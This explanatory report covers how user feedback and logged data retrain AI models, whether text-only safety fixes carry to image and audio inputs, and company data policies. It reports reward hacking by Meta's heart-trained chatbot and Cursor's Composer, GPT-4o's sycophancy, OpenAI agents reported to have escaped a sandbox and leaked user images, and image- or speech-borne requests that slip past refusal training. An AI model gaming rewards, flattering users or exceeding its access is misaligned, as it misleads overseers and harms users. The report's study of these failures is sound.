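# How interface feedback and passive user data shape model weights, and whether safety fixes carry across modalities

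## How user data changes a model, and what counts as a fix carrying over

Many of the companies that operate chatbots, coding assistants and image generators train their models further on some of what people type, click, accept and upload, because this data shows what works in the product. But training a model to earn approval can make it flatter people, and material that nobody intended as training data can shape the answers everyone else gets. Companies respond to unwanted behaviour with safety fixes, and they make many of these in text alone, by training a model to refuse written requests or by filtering written data. Many of the same models now also take in images, audio and video, and some produce them. A fix made in text may or may not carry over when the request or the output is an image or audio.

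### Weights and the stages of training

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the incomplete sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model's early guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the words people really write more probable, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. The model predicts text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation.

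Engineers call each such alteration a gradient update. Suppose the model gives the correct next word, "right", a probability of 0.20. The program computes a loss, usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which here comes to about 1.61. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and the program moves each weight a small step against its own slope:

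new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

Engineers choose the learning rate, which is a small number. If the probability of "right" rises to 0.25, the loss drops to about 1.39. A training step on one sentence also changes weights that the model uses for many other sentences. This is why training on one kind of material can change behaviour on another, and why anyone would expect a fix to carry over.

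Developers apply these updates in three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and, increasingly, images and sound. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of update to a smaller collection of good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from ratings of its own responses rather than from an ideal answer. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, reward signals rate the responses the model writes to a prompt, and the update makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

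Those signals come from several sources at once. OpenAI's list includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters a good deal. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. After that and other changes, the model flattered people so noticeably that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

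### What users reveal, and how much they mean by it

Explicit feedback is a deliberate reaction through the interface, such as clicking the thumbs-down on a chatbot's recipe because the oven temperature is absurd. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the company infers from what the person does next, as when a programmer presses a key to accept a suggested line of code. It also occurs in conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who responds to a chart with "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which implies that the first attempt fell short. Passive user data is whatever the company logs in normal use without the person meaning to teach anything. If someone photographs a letter from a landlord, asks what it means and closes the app after reading the answer, the company may still hold the photograph, the question and the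 reply.

Implicit feedback has to be interpreted, which introduces errors. Liu and colleagues sort follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something missing. When two of them labelled the same 54 or so conversations by hand, they agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the exact kind of feedback, kappa was 0.60. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn of the conversations, it found only about 36 per cent of the feedback that the human annotators had marked, and about 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback. A current model would probably do better than this small, old one, but a company that sorts millions of messages this way will still train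 its model partly on mislabelled messages.

The categories also overlap. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if people who have opted out of training rate a response, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to that rating, which can include a lot of passive data.

### Routes into the weights

The most direct route is training on transcripts. The company filters out stored conversations it does not want and trains the model on the rest with ordinary next-token prediction. OpenAI states that ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. That wording is broad enough to cover this route and the others below.

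A second way to use feedback is through a reward model. Engineers train this separate model on past reactions to predict how a person would rate a response, then use its score as the reward when they train the main model with reinforcement learning. This lets them score any number of new responses using a limited number of clicks. But the main model may find ways to raise the score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

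Developers can also skip the separate model and update directly on good and bad examples, pushing towards answers that people praised or accepted and away from those they criticised or rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the arithmetic for a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Say the makers want a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. They can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

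0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.25. The update raises the probability of each accepted suggestion in proportion to its reward and lowers that of each rejected one. Nobody tells the model what good code is; the programmers' keystrokes supply the whole lesson. (The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.) The method needs reactions to the model as it currently stands, since reactions to an older version describe suggestions the new one might not make. That need pushes companies towards rapid cycles: Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe recalculating all the weights of Cursor's coding agent from user reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

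The last method learns from the user's next message without turning it into a score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the user's follow-up first. For example, if the user replies "I said YES or NO only", training makes the extra words in the original answer less likely.

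Chat memory is separate from training and does not change the model's weights. The system stores information about one person and gives it to the model as extra input in later chats. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI compares its first version of memory to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. A newer background process reviews past chats and updates the record, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. Anthropic offers a similar feature for its model Claude, which can carry a changed deadline from one conversation into the next. Users can inspect, correct and delete these notes, but they have no comparable control over a weight update, which affects everyone who uses the model. Opting out of training at OpenAI covers only new conversations. Remembered information can also contribute to training, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company may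 use it to improve its models if the user has a personal account and leaves the relevant setting on.

### How pictures and sound reach a language model

None of these routes requires the data to be text. OpenAI may use images and files from personal accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, and it also lists audio and video among the content it collects from people in Europe. But developers commonly give a language model extensive safety training in text and add image or audio input afterwards. Many safety fixes therefore exist only in text, and the way a model takes in other kinds of data affects whether those fixes can carry over to them.

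In the simplest arrangement, a speech recogniser transcribes what the person said and an ordinary language model receives the transcript. A text-only fix then applies to speech exactly as it would to typing, provided the recogniser gets the words right. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sound, so the language model never receives them. The equivalent for images is to have another system describe the picture in words.

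In the second design, an encoder, a network that turns an image or a recording into lists of numbers, feeds the language model directly. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, is usually built. An adapter, a small network between the encoder and the language model, converts the encoder's numbers into the format the language model uses for words. Developers first train the adapter on captioned pictures while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. They then fine-tune on tasks such as answering questions about a picture.

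The language model learned to refuse from written examples, but the adapter's output can be very unlike text. In one version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, Yang and colleagues found that image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from one another. Across a handful of open models, a wider gap between image and text went with a higher rate of unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.71), though that is too few models to settle much. Their intervention is better evidence. They added a penalty on the distance during adapter training, used no safety data, and cut the unsafe rate by up to 16.3 per cent. At least some of the refusal training was therefore still there, but images had not been triggering it.

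Omni-models take text, images, audio and often video, and their developers train all the parts together. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a current one. The model starts much like the second design, with a frozen language model and encoders for vision, general audio and spatial audio. The general audio encoder produces one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second spoken question becomes about 62 tokens. The team then unfreezes everything and trains on roughly 2.5 trillion tokens, of which 1.1 trillion are text, 0.7 trillion audio, 0.35 trillion images and the rest video. Reinforcement learning follows across text, vision and audio, with rewards for behaving consistently across input types. The team says it did this because the model still did worse on spoken queries than on written ones after the preceding stage. Joint training lets developers apply a fix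 in every modality at once, but doesn't require them to.

In practice, some speech models behave more like transcription than others. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared several with pipelines that transcribed the speech and then used the same language model. On sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox agreed with its pipeline almost perfectly (kappa 0.93), and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged from its pipeline more often, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether a film review was favourable. A text-only fix would presumably carry over more reliably to Ultravox than to Qwen2-Audio, though Billa's tasks were classification and common-sense questions and did not involve refusals.

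*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between spoken and written versions of the same requests. If the two versions produce internal representations that differ by at most δ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), then the probability of any given kind of output differs by at most √(δ/2). When δ is 0.02, the limit is 0.1, so a model that refuses 95 per cent of the written requests must refuse at least 85 per cent of the spoken ones. The same limit applies to harmful answers, so a closer match between modalities carries faults across as readily as fixes.

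Two studies of the internals of such models suggest where a fix fails to carry over. *Risk Awareness Injection* traces the weakness of vision-language models to danger cues in the image that fade as they pass through the language model. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal in audio models depends mainly on the inherited language model.

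### Refusing an input, and producing a safe output

A safety fix can carry over in two senses. The first is that the model still refuses a harmful request when the form of the input changes but the reply is still text. For example, a model that refuses a typed request for bomb-making instructions might answer if the user photographs a handwritten note with the same words or says them aloud.

The other concerns output. A model may write inoffensive text and still generate a degrading picture of a real person or imitate someone's voice. The harm is then in the image or audio, and training against harmful text may have no effect on it. If a chatbot passes image requests to a separate generator, refusal training can make the chatbot decline to pass them on, but it doesn't change the generator's weights.

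Whether a text safety filter also works for speech depends on how the model is built. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in two parts, a Thinker that writes text and a Talker that turns it into speech. The Qwen Team separated them partly so that a safety filter could act on the text before the Talker voiced it. Such a filter can block a harmful sentence, but it can't detect whose voice the Talker is using. The Talker also has four training stages of its own, one of which uses pairs of better and worse speech samples. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the language model itself predicts audio tokens, which a decoder converts into sound. A text-only filter can't check those tokens unless the system also writes the words out or transcribes the resulting audio.

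### Measuring whether a fix carried over

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues call this the "unsafe rate" and calculate it by having a judge model mark each response as harmful or not, then dividing the number marked harmful by the number of prompts. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second, so neither number is very informative without the other.

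In an invented example, a developer trains a vision-language model to refuse harmful written requests, then tests it on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, presenting each once as typed text and once inside an image.

| Measure | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, typed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Attack success rate, in an image | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
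| Over-refusal, typed | 6 of 200 (3%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Over-refusal, in an image | 6 of 200 (3%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The attack success rate falls by 35 percentage points for typed requests but only 5 for image requests, so very little of the protection has carried over. Much of the over-refusal has carried over, since the model now refuses 24 more harmless image requests than before while giving 10 fewer harmful answers. A developer who tested only typed requests would conclude that the fix worked.

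A model can also have a low attack success rate because it cannot read the attack. If it cannot make out the handwriting in a photograph, it will not give a harmful answer to the request, and it will look safe until it gets a better image encoder. Testers can check for this by asking the model to read harmless requests in the same kind of image.

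## What companies say they collect and train on

Most of the public evidence about which user data companies train on comes from their privacy policies, help pages and settings menus. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared these documents for six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study did not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to find any other documents linked from the sign-up screens and menus. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mainly against California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

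The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on people's chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy doesn't mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, and their own table marks Amazon's default as "not specified". They also found that four of the six appear to train on children's chats. Google did so only if a teenager opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably train on their chats too.

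Meta's policies gave users no clear way to opt out. They also allowed training on posts, photos and captions from Meta's other products, but not on private messages. Microsoft used Bing searches and people's interactions with its advertisements. King and colleagues had to read six documents to find the rules for OpenAI alone.

### The rules in late 2026

Policies change often, and most of the rules below are newer than that comparison. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describe the rules as of autumn 2026. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, began training on data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant in April 2026. The rules for Claude date from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The table's information on Meta comes from King and colleagues and may be out of date.

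| Company | What it may train on | Personal accounts | Business accounts | How long it keeps data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Chats, files, images | On by default | Off by default | Saved chats indefinitely, as of May 2025; temporary chats up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Google (Gemini) | Chats, uploads, transcripts of speech | On by default | Separate terms | 18 months, adjustable; chats that staff have reviewed, up to 3 years | October 2026 |
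| Anthropic (Claude) | Chats, coding sessions | User chooses | Exempt | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | October 2025 |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Prompts, suggestions, nearby code, usage | On by default | Exempt | No period announced | 24 April 2026 |
| Meta (Meta AI), from King and colleagues | Chats, posts, photos | On, with no clear opt-out | Not reported | As long as Meta needs it | May 2025 |

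The entry for Anthropic is open to dispute. Until 2025 the company trained on chats only if users had opted in. That August it began showing existing users a pop-up about training, and after 8 October they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving people a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allows training unless the user disables the setting, and King and colleagues read it the same way. If someone clicked through without reading, their chats may well have ended up in the training data. The choice also determines whether Anthropic keeps a chat for 30 days or five years. Anthropic's change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, confirms that users still had control over training in July 2026.

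Opting out of training disables more features in some products than in others. A ChatGPT user can turn off the setting called "Improve the model for everyone" and keep a full chat history. Google's equivalent, "Keep activity", controls both training and history. Anyone who turns it off stops seeing new chats in their saved activity and can't connect Gemini to Google Workspace, so a person who wants Gemini to search their email has to leave it on. Google also states that Gemini's settings don't govern its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

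Defaults also differ by modality. Google may train on transcripts of conversations with Gemini Live, its voice and video assistant, but it leaves out the audio, video and shared screens unless the user turns on a further setting. It treats an uploaded photograph like any other prompt. OpenAI has a separate control for voice, and another for additional material from the environments in which its coding agent Codex works. Changing the main ChatGPT setting does not change the Codex one. OpenAI may also train on content from people who have opted out when they use Trusted Access programmes such as Daybreak Blue, which it offers for more sensitive work. It says it does this to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

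### How feedback overrides an opt-out

The most important exception is that clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can let OpenAI train on the entire conversation, even if the person has opted out. For example, if someone who has turned training off pastes in a medical report, discusses it and then clicks thumbs-down because ChatGPT got a date wrong, OpenAI may train on the report and everything the person said about it.

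This exception is missing from a version of OpenAI's training rules dated 13 March 2026 but appears in an undated copy. OpenAI may have changed the rule between the two versions, or one version may only explain it more fully.

Google has a similar rule, which can cover more than the conversation the user is rating. If "Keep activity" is off and a user sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including any uploads and connected-app data they contain. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google keeps the reviewed portion for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

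Anthropic's five-year retention period covers feedback as well as chats. Wheeler reads the policy as letting the company process content even after users opt out, if they report it through feedback or the company flags it for safety review. "Process" is broader than "train". Neither Wheeler's summary nor Anthropic's announcement specifies how much of the surrounding conversation is included with a rating.

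GitHub, by contrast, says it counts ratings as interaction data and excludes all interaction data from people who have opted out, so a thumbs-down from one of them should not be used in training. OpenAI also offers a feedback setting to business customers. If an organisation enables it, members can click thumbs-down in the Playground, a page for trying out models, and share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

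These exceptions affect what the model learns as well as people's privacy. When users have opted out, the conversations that still reach training are largely those that pleased or annoyed them enough to click a feedback button, so they are unlikely to be typical.

### What GitHub collects while people code

GitHub has published an unusually specific list of what it may collect from individual Copilot users. Since 24 April 2026 it has covered:

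- suggestions that the programmer accepted or modified;
- prompts, including any code shown to the model;
- the code around the cursor;
- comments and documentation that the programmer writes;
- file names, the structure of the repository (the project's store of code) and how the programmer moves around it;
- use of features such as chat and inline suggestions;
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

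Only the ratings are explicit feedback. Accepting or changing a suggestion is implicit feedback, and most of the rest is passive user data.

GitHub promises not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning files in storage. This promise doesn't cover the code Copilot has to process while someone is working in a private repository. GitHub may train on that code unless the person opts out.

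GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says that opting out stops collection from that point forward. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, which must respect the same opt-outs, but not with outside AI companies for their own training. It also promises to filter out sensitive data, and to de-identify or aggregate personal data "when possible", which leaves GitHub considerable discretion.

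### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links to the images were not publicly listed. The company was already investigating its agents because it had announced in July that some had escaped a restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents had sent data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems to outside websites, and that this was the first publicly known case of them mishandling user data. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's incident page: "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

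The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data for part of its training, according to the company, former employees and outside researchers cited in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). All the images came from accounts that allowed training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says the users had agreed to this, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is safer because the setting is on by default, and some of these people may never have known it existed. OpenAI excludes data from business accounts unless an administrator has opted in.

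To de-identify the material, OpenAI strips out metadata and account details before training, then uses a version of its Privacy Filter, a tool for finding personal information, to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* promotes the filter as detecting far more than standard tools. The company said it could not link the images back to user accounts, which presumably also makes it hard to warn the people affected.

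None of these steps would hide a face, so someone could still recognise a friend in a photograph after OpenAI had removed the name attached to the file. King and colleagues report that Microsoft told users it tries to blur faces in uploaded images, and nothing OpenAI described goes that far. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Seetharaman and colleagues that its anonymised data may still contain identifying information.

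OpenAI would not tell reporters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or exactly when the agents had posted them. It said only that the leaks came before the safeguards it added after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin reports 53 images, but The Brussels Times notes that the figure could mean 53 users, each of whom might have uploaded several. Most of the images were offline by late September, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest removed. The wider investigation was still far from finished in October, when Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) put the material under review at roughly 50 petabytes.

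The disclosure is stronger evidence than any privacy policy because it shows that users' uploads had reached systems OpenAI uses for training and testing, though not that OpenAI had used these particular images to update any model's weights.

### Between permission and the weights

Privacy policies are good evidence of what a company collects and what it has given itself permission to do. It is much harder to establish whether the company used a particular item, how heavily, and with what result. If someone uploads a photograph of a rash to an account with training switched on, the company might filter it out, use it for a separate safety system, or add it to the main model's training data. Anthropic, for example, lists better detection of harmful content among the benefits of sharing data. In the main model's training data, the photograph might appear once among trillions of tokens or repeatedly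 in a small set of medical examples. The same sentence in a privacy policy can cover all of these cases, although their effects on the chatbot's weights range from none to noticeable.

A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these still leave much undisclosed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among its sources, alongside public data, data from partners, work by human trainers and synthetic data. It puts the total at trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and audiovisual material, some of which may include personal information. It doesn't break the total down by source, so readers can't tell how much comes from user chats. King and colleagues had expected little from the law because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

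Deletion rules have a similar limit. If a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic will not use it in future training. But King and colleagues point out that a company may still benefit from deleted data through models it has already trained.

Companies seldom report the results of training on user data, though Cursor has published some details of its coding models. Before extending collection to its customers, GitHub trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees and reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gave no figures. Acceptance is also one of the signals GitHub collects for training, so a higher rate means that programmers accepted more suggestions, which doesn't necessarily mean the code was better.

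## Live products trained on user reactions

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each described what happened when they trained a live product on its users' reactions. Meta's account is the most informative about cause and effect. The company trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much a user's heart reaction counted, then ran an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of people. Because the groups were random, a large difference between them almost certainly comes from the training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, published a few headline results for its new models. OpenAI changed several things about GPT-4o at once and had to work out afterwards why the model had become so flattering.

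### Hearts in Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts over thumbs ratings after checking which reactions correlated with new users still being active in their second week. Hearts had the strongest correlation, even after they controlled for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. This doesn't show that hearts bring people back, since people who already like the chatbot presumably leave more of them.

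The researchers then built a reward model from a million replies. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of these would have had hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10 per cent, or 100,000. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. A small version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, learned to predict the label. If the model assigns probability p to a heart, its loss is −ln p when the user left one and −ln(1 − p) when the user didn't. Most of the zeros mean only that the user pressed nothing, not that they disliked the reply.

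Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model ranked them correctly about 85 per cent of the time. It also predicted which of ten earlier versions of the chatbot had earned more hearts from the public, with a correlation of 0.95. But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten to score well on the reward model, so this is weak evidence that the scores stay reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise them. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

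Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot itself, a larger Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the training program moved the model's weights towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight for hearts varied.

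| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of hearts in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from real users, against baseline | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public. The baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts per million replies, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent, and for the aggressive version's from about 19 to 37 per cent. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, whereas Meta randomised people, and one user might send dozens of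 prompts and heart every reply. Correcting for this could well erase the smaller gain but would be unlikely to erase the larger one.

The most obvious change was that replies became bubblier, with more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer manner is presumably most welcome.

The chatbot also started saying goodbye for no reason. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot learned to produce them. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them well and said goodbye, and it responded in much the same way to each of the next few messages. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in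 the aggressive version, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled in the moderate one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Helpfulness fell by about 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies, with a formula that gives a reply scoring d points higher than another a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) of being better. If the published averages are on that scale, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means the baseline's reply would be better in about 56 per cent of comparisons. Most users would struggle to notice this loss in a single conversation.

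### Why refusals earn few hearts

The heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get into an ex-partner's email is unlikely to send a heart if it declines, but might if it explains how. The label can't distinguish a bad reply from a good reply that the user didn't want. Collecting more hearts from the same people would make the measurements more precise without removing this bias.

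Han and colleagues tried to filter adversarial examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. They decided against heavier filtering because it might introduce other biases, so they left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to maintain safety.

It is not clear how well that worked. Safety violations rose from 11.4 per cent to 12.8 per cent in the moderate version, which looks like an effect of the bias. But tripling the weight on hearts did not raise violations further, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The rise may also have a more ordinary cause. Training can move a model only so far before the penalty for straying outweighs the gains, and any extra reward, even a harmless one, uses up some of that room. Han and colleagues mention this limited "optimization budget", but they also report that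 the safety and heart rewards tended to conflict. A fourth version, with an irrelevant reward in place of the hearts, would have helped to separate the two explanations. There is direct evidence that the reward model was biased against refusals, but only suggestive evidence that this bias made the chatbot less safe.

The same bias should affect any product that learns from user approval, such as thumbs ratings. A separate safety reward can offset it, but the product's developers then have to choose how strong to make that reward and recheck it whenever they give user approval more weight.

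### Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it generates far more feedback than a heart button. Cursor rewards the model for accepted suggestions, penalises it for rejected ones, and neither rewards nor penalises it when it makes no suggestion.

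Jackson and colleagues used acceptances and rejections to change the weights of Cursor's Tab model, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor could instead have left the model unchanged and added a separate filter. Jackson and colleagues cite an analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot had such a filter, a small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the filter's score fell below 15 per cent. Jackson and colleagues wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, since it already had a much richer representation of the code than any such filter.

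The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 100 suggestions and the programmer accepted 30, the new one would make 79 in the same period. The programmer would again accept about 30, but would have to ignore only 49 bad suggestions instead of 70. Most of what the model learned was when not to make a suggestion, which is sensible and is what the reward encouraged.

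These figures compare a model with its predecessor. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they assigned programmers at random or whether anything else about the model had changed, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from user reactions. As with GitHub's figures, a line counts as accepted even if the programmer later finds a bug in it.

### Retraining Composer every few hours

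Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles larger jobs that involve reading files, running commands and editing code across a whole project. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is the weak point of these simulations, because a programmer's computer is fairly easy to reproduce but their behavior isn't. So Cursor also trains Composer on what real programmers do with its work.

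Cursor starts each training cycle with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version of its model. It converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and tests whether anything has got worse before releasing the new version. Cursor keeps the cycle to five hours partly as a safeguard, since Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

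For Composer 1.5 they report these changes from A/B tests:

- the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often;
- users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages;
- responses arrived 10.3 per cent faster.

These are better measures than acceptance alone, because an edit that a programmer accepts and soon deletes doesn't count as a success. Apart from the gain in speed, the improvements are small, and all of them are reported without margins of error. The number of dissatisfied messages could also fall for a bad reason, such as frustrated users giving up without complaining.

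User reactions also seem to be a fairly late adjustment to the model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes building the next version by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, further on code and then using reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Most of its coding ability presumably comes from those stages. Cursor still promotes the product partly through its training on real user interactions. Its *Composer* page, under a banner announcing that Cursor is now Grok Build, features an account of that training alongside the newer Composer 2.5.

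### Two ways to dodge a penalty

Composer exploited two flaws in its reward. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The model doesn't need to plan this. The probabilities of its possible next actions must add up to one, so if training keeps lowering the probability of honest attempts at hard tasks, the probability of everything else rises. That includes broken calls, which training never made less likely because Cursor had thrown those examples away. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

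The other, subtler flaw was that part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so Composer could be penalized for a risky edit but not for asking the user a question. Composer began asking for clarification when it should have been writing code. Cursor wanted the agent to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking. The share of responses containing edits dropped sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

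Training on hearts had the opposite effect at Meta, where the chatbot asked fewer questions. Meta's users tended to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so a question that prolonged it was unlikely to get one. At Cursor, the model could avoid having its code graded by asking a question instead. Neither result is much evidence about whether users like questions.

### Do real users expose cheating?

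Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because every step between the user's screen and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. In live training, they write, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real programmers have work to finish and notice when it isn't done.

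Their argument assumes, as they state themselves, that the reward captures what users want. In Meta's experiment, it didn't. The aggressive version kept saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, and real users gave it 28 per cent more hearts. Anyone who looked only at hearts would have picked it as the best of the three. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words.

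Cursor's own examples are only slightly more encouraging. It caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the broken tool calls went unpunished because Cursor was discarding the evidence. Cheating in simulations is sometimes noticed too. During the simulated training of Composer 2, Cursor saw the model leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments and at times use only the terminal, ignoring its other tools. The company added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate cases. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. It found a leftover cache file, worked out the format, and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both cases without involving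 users.

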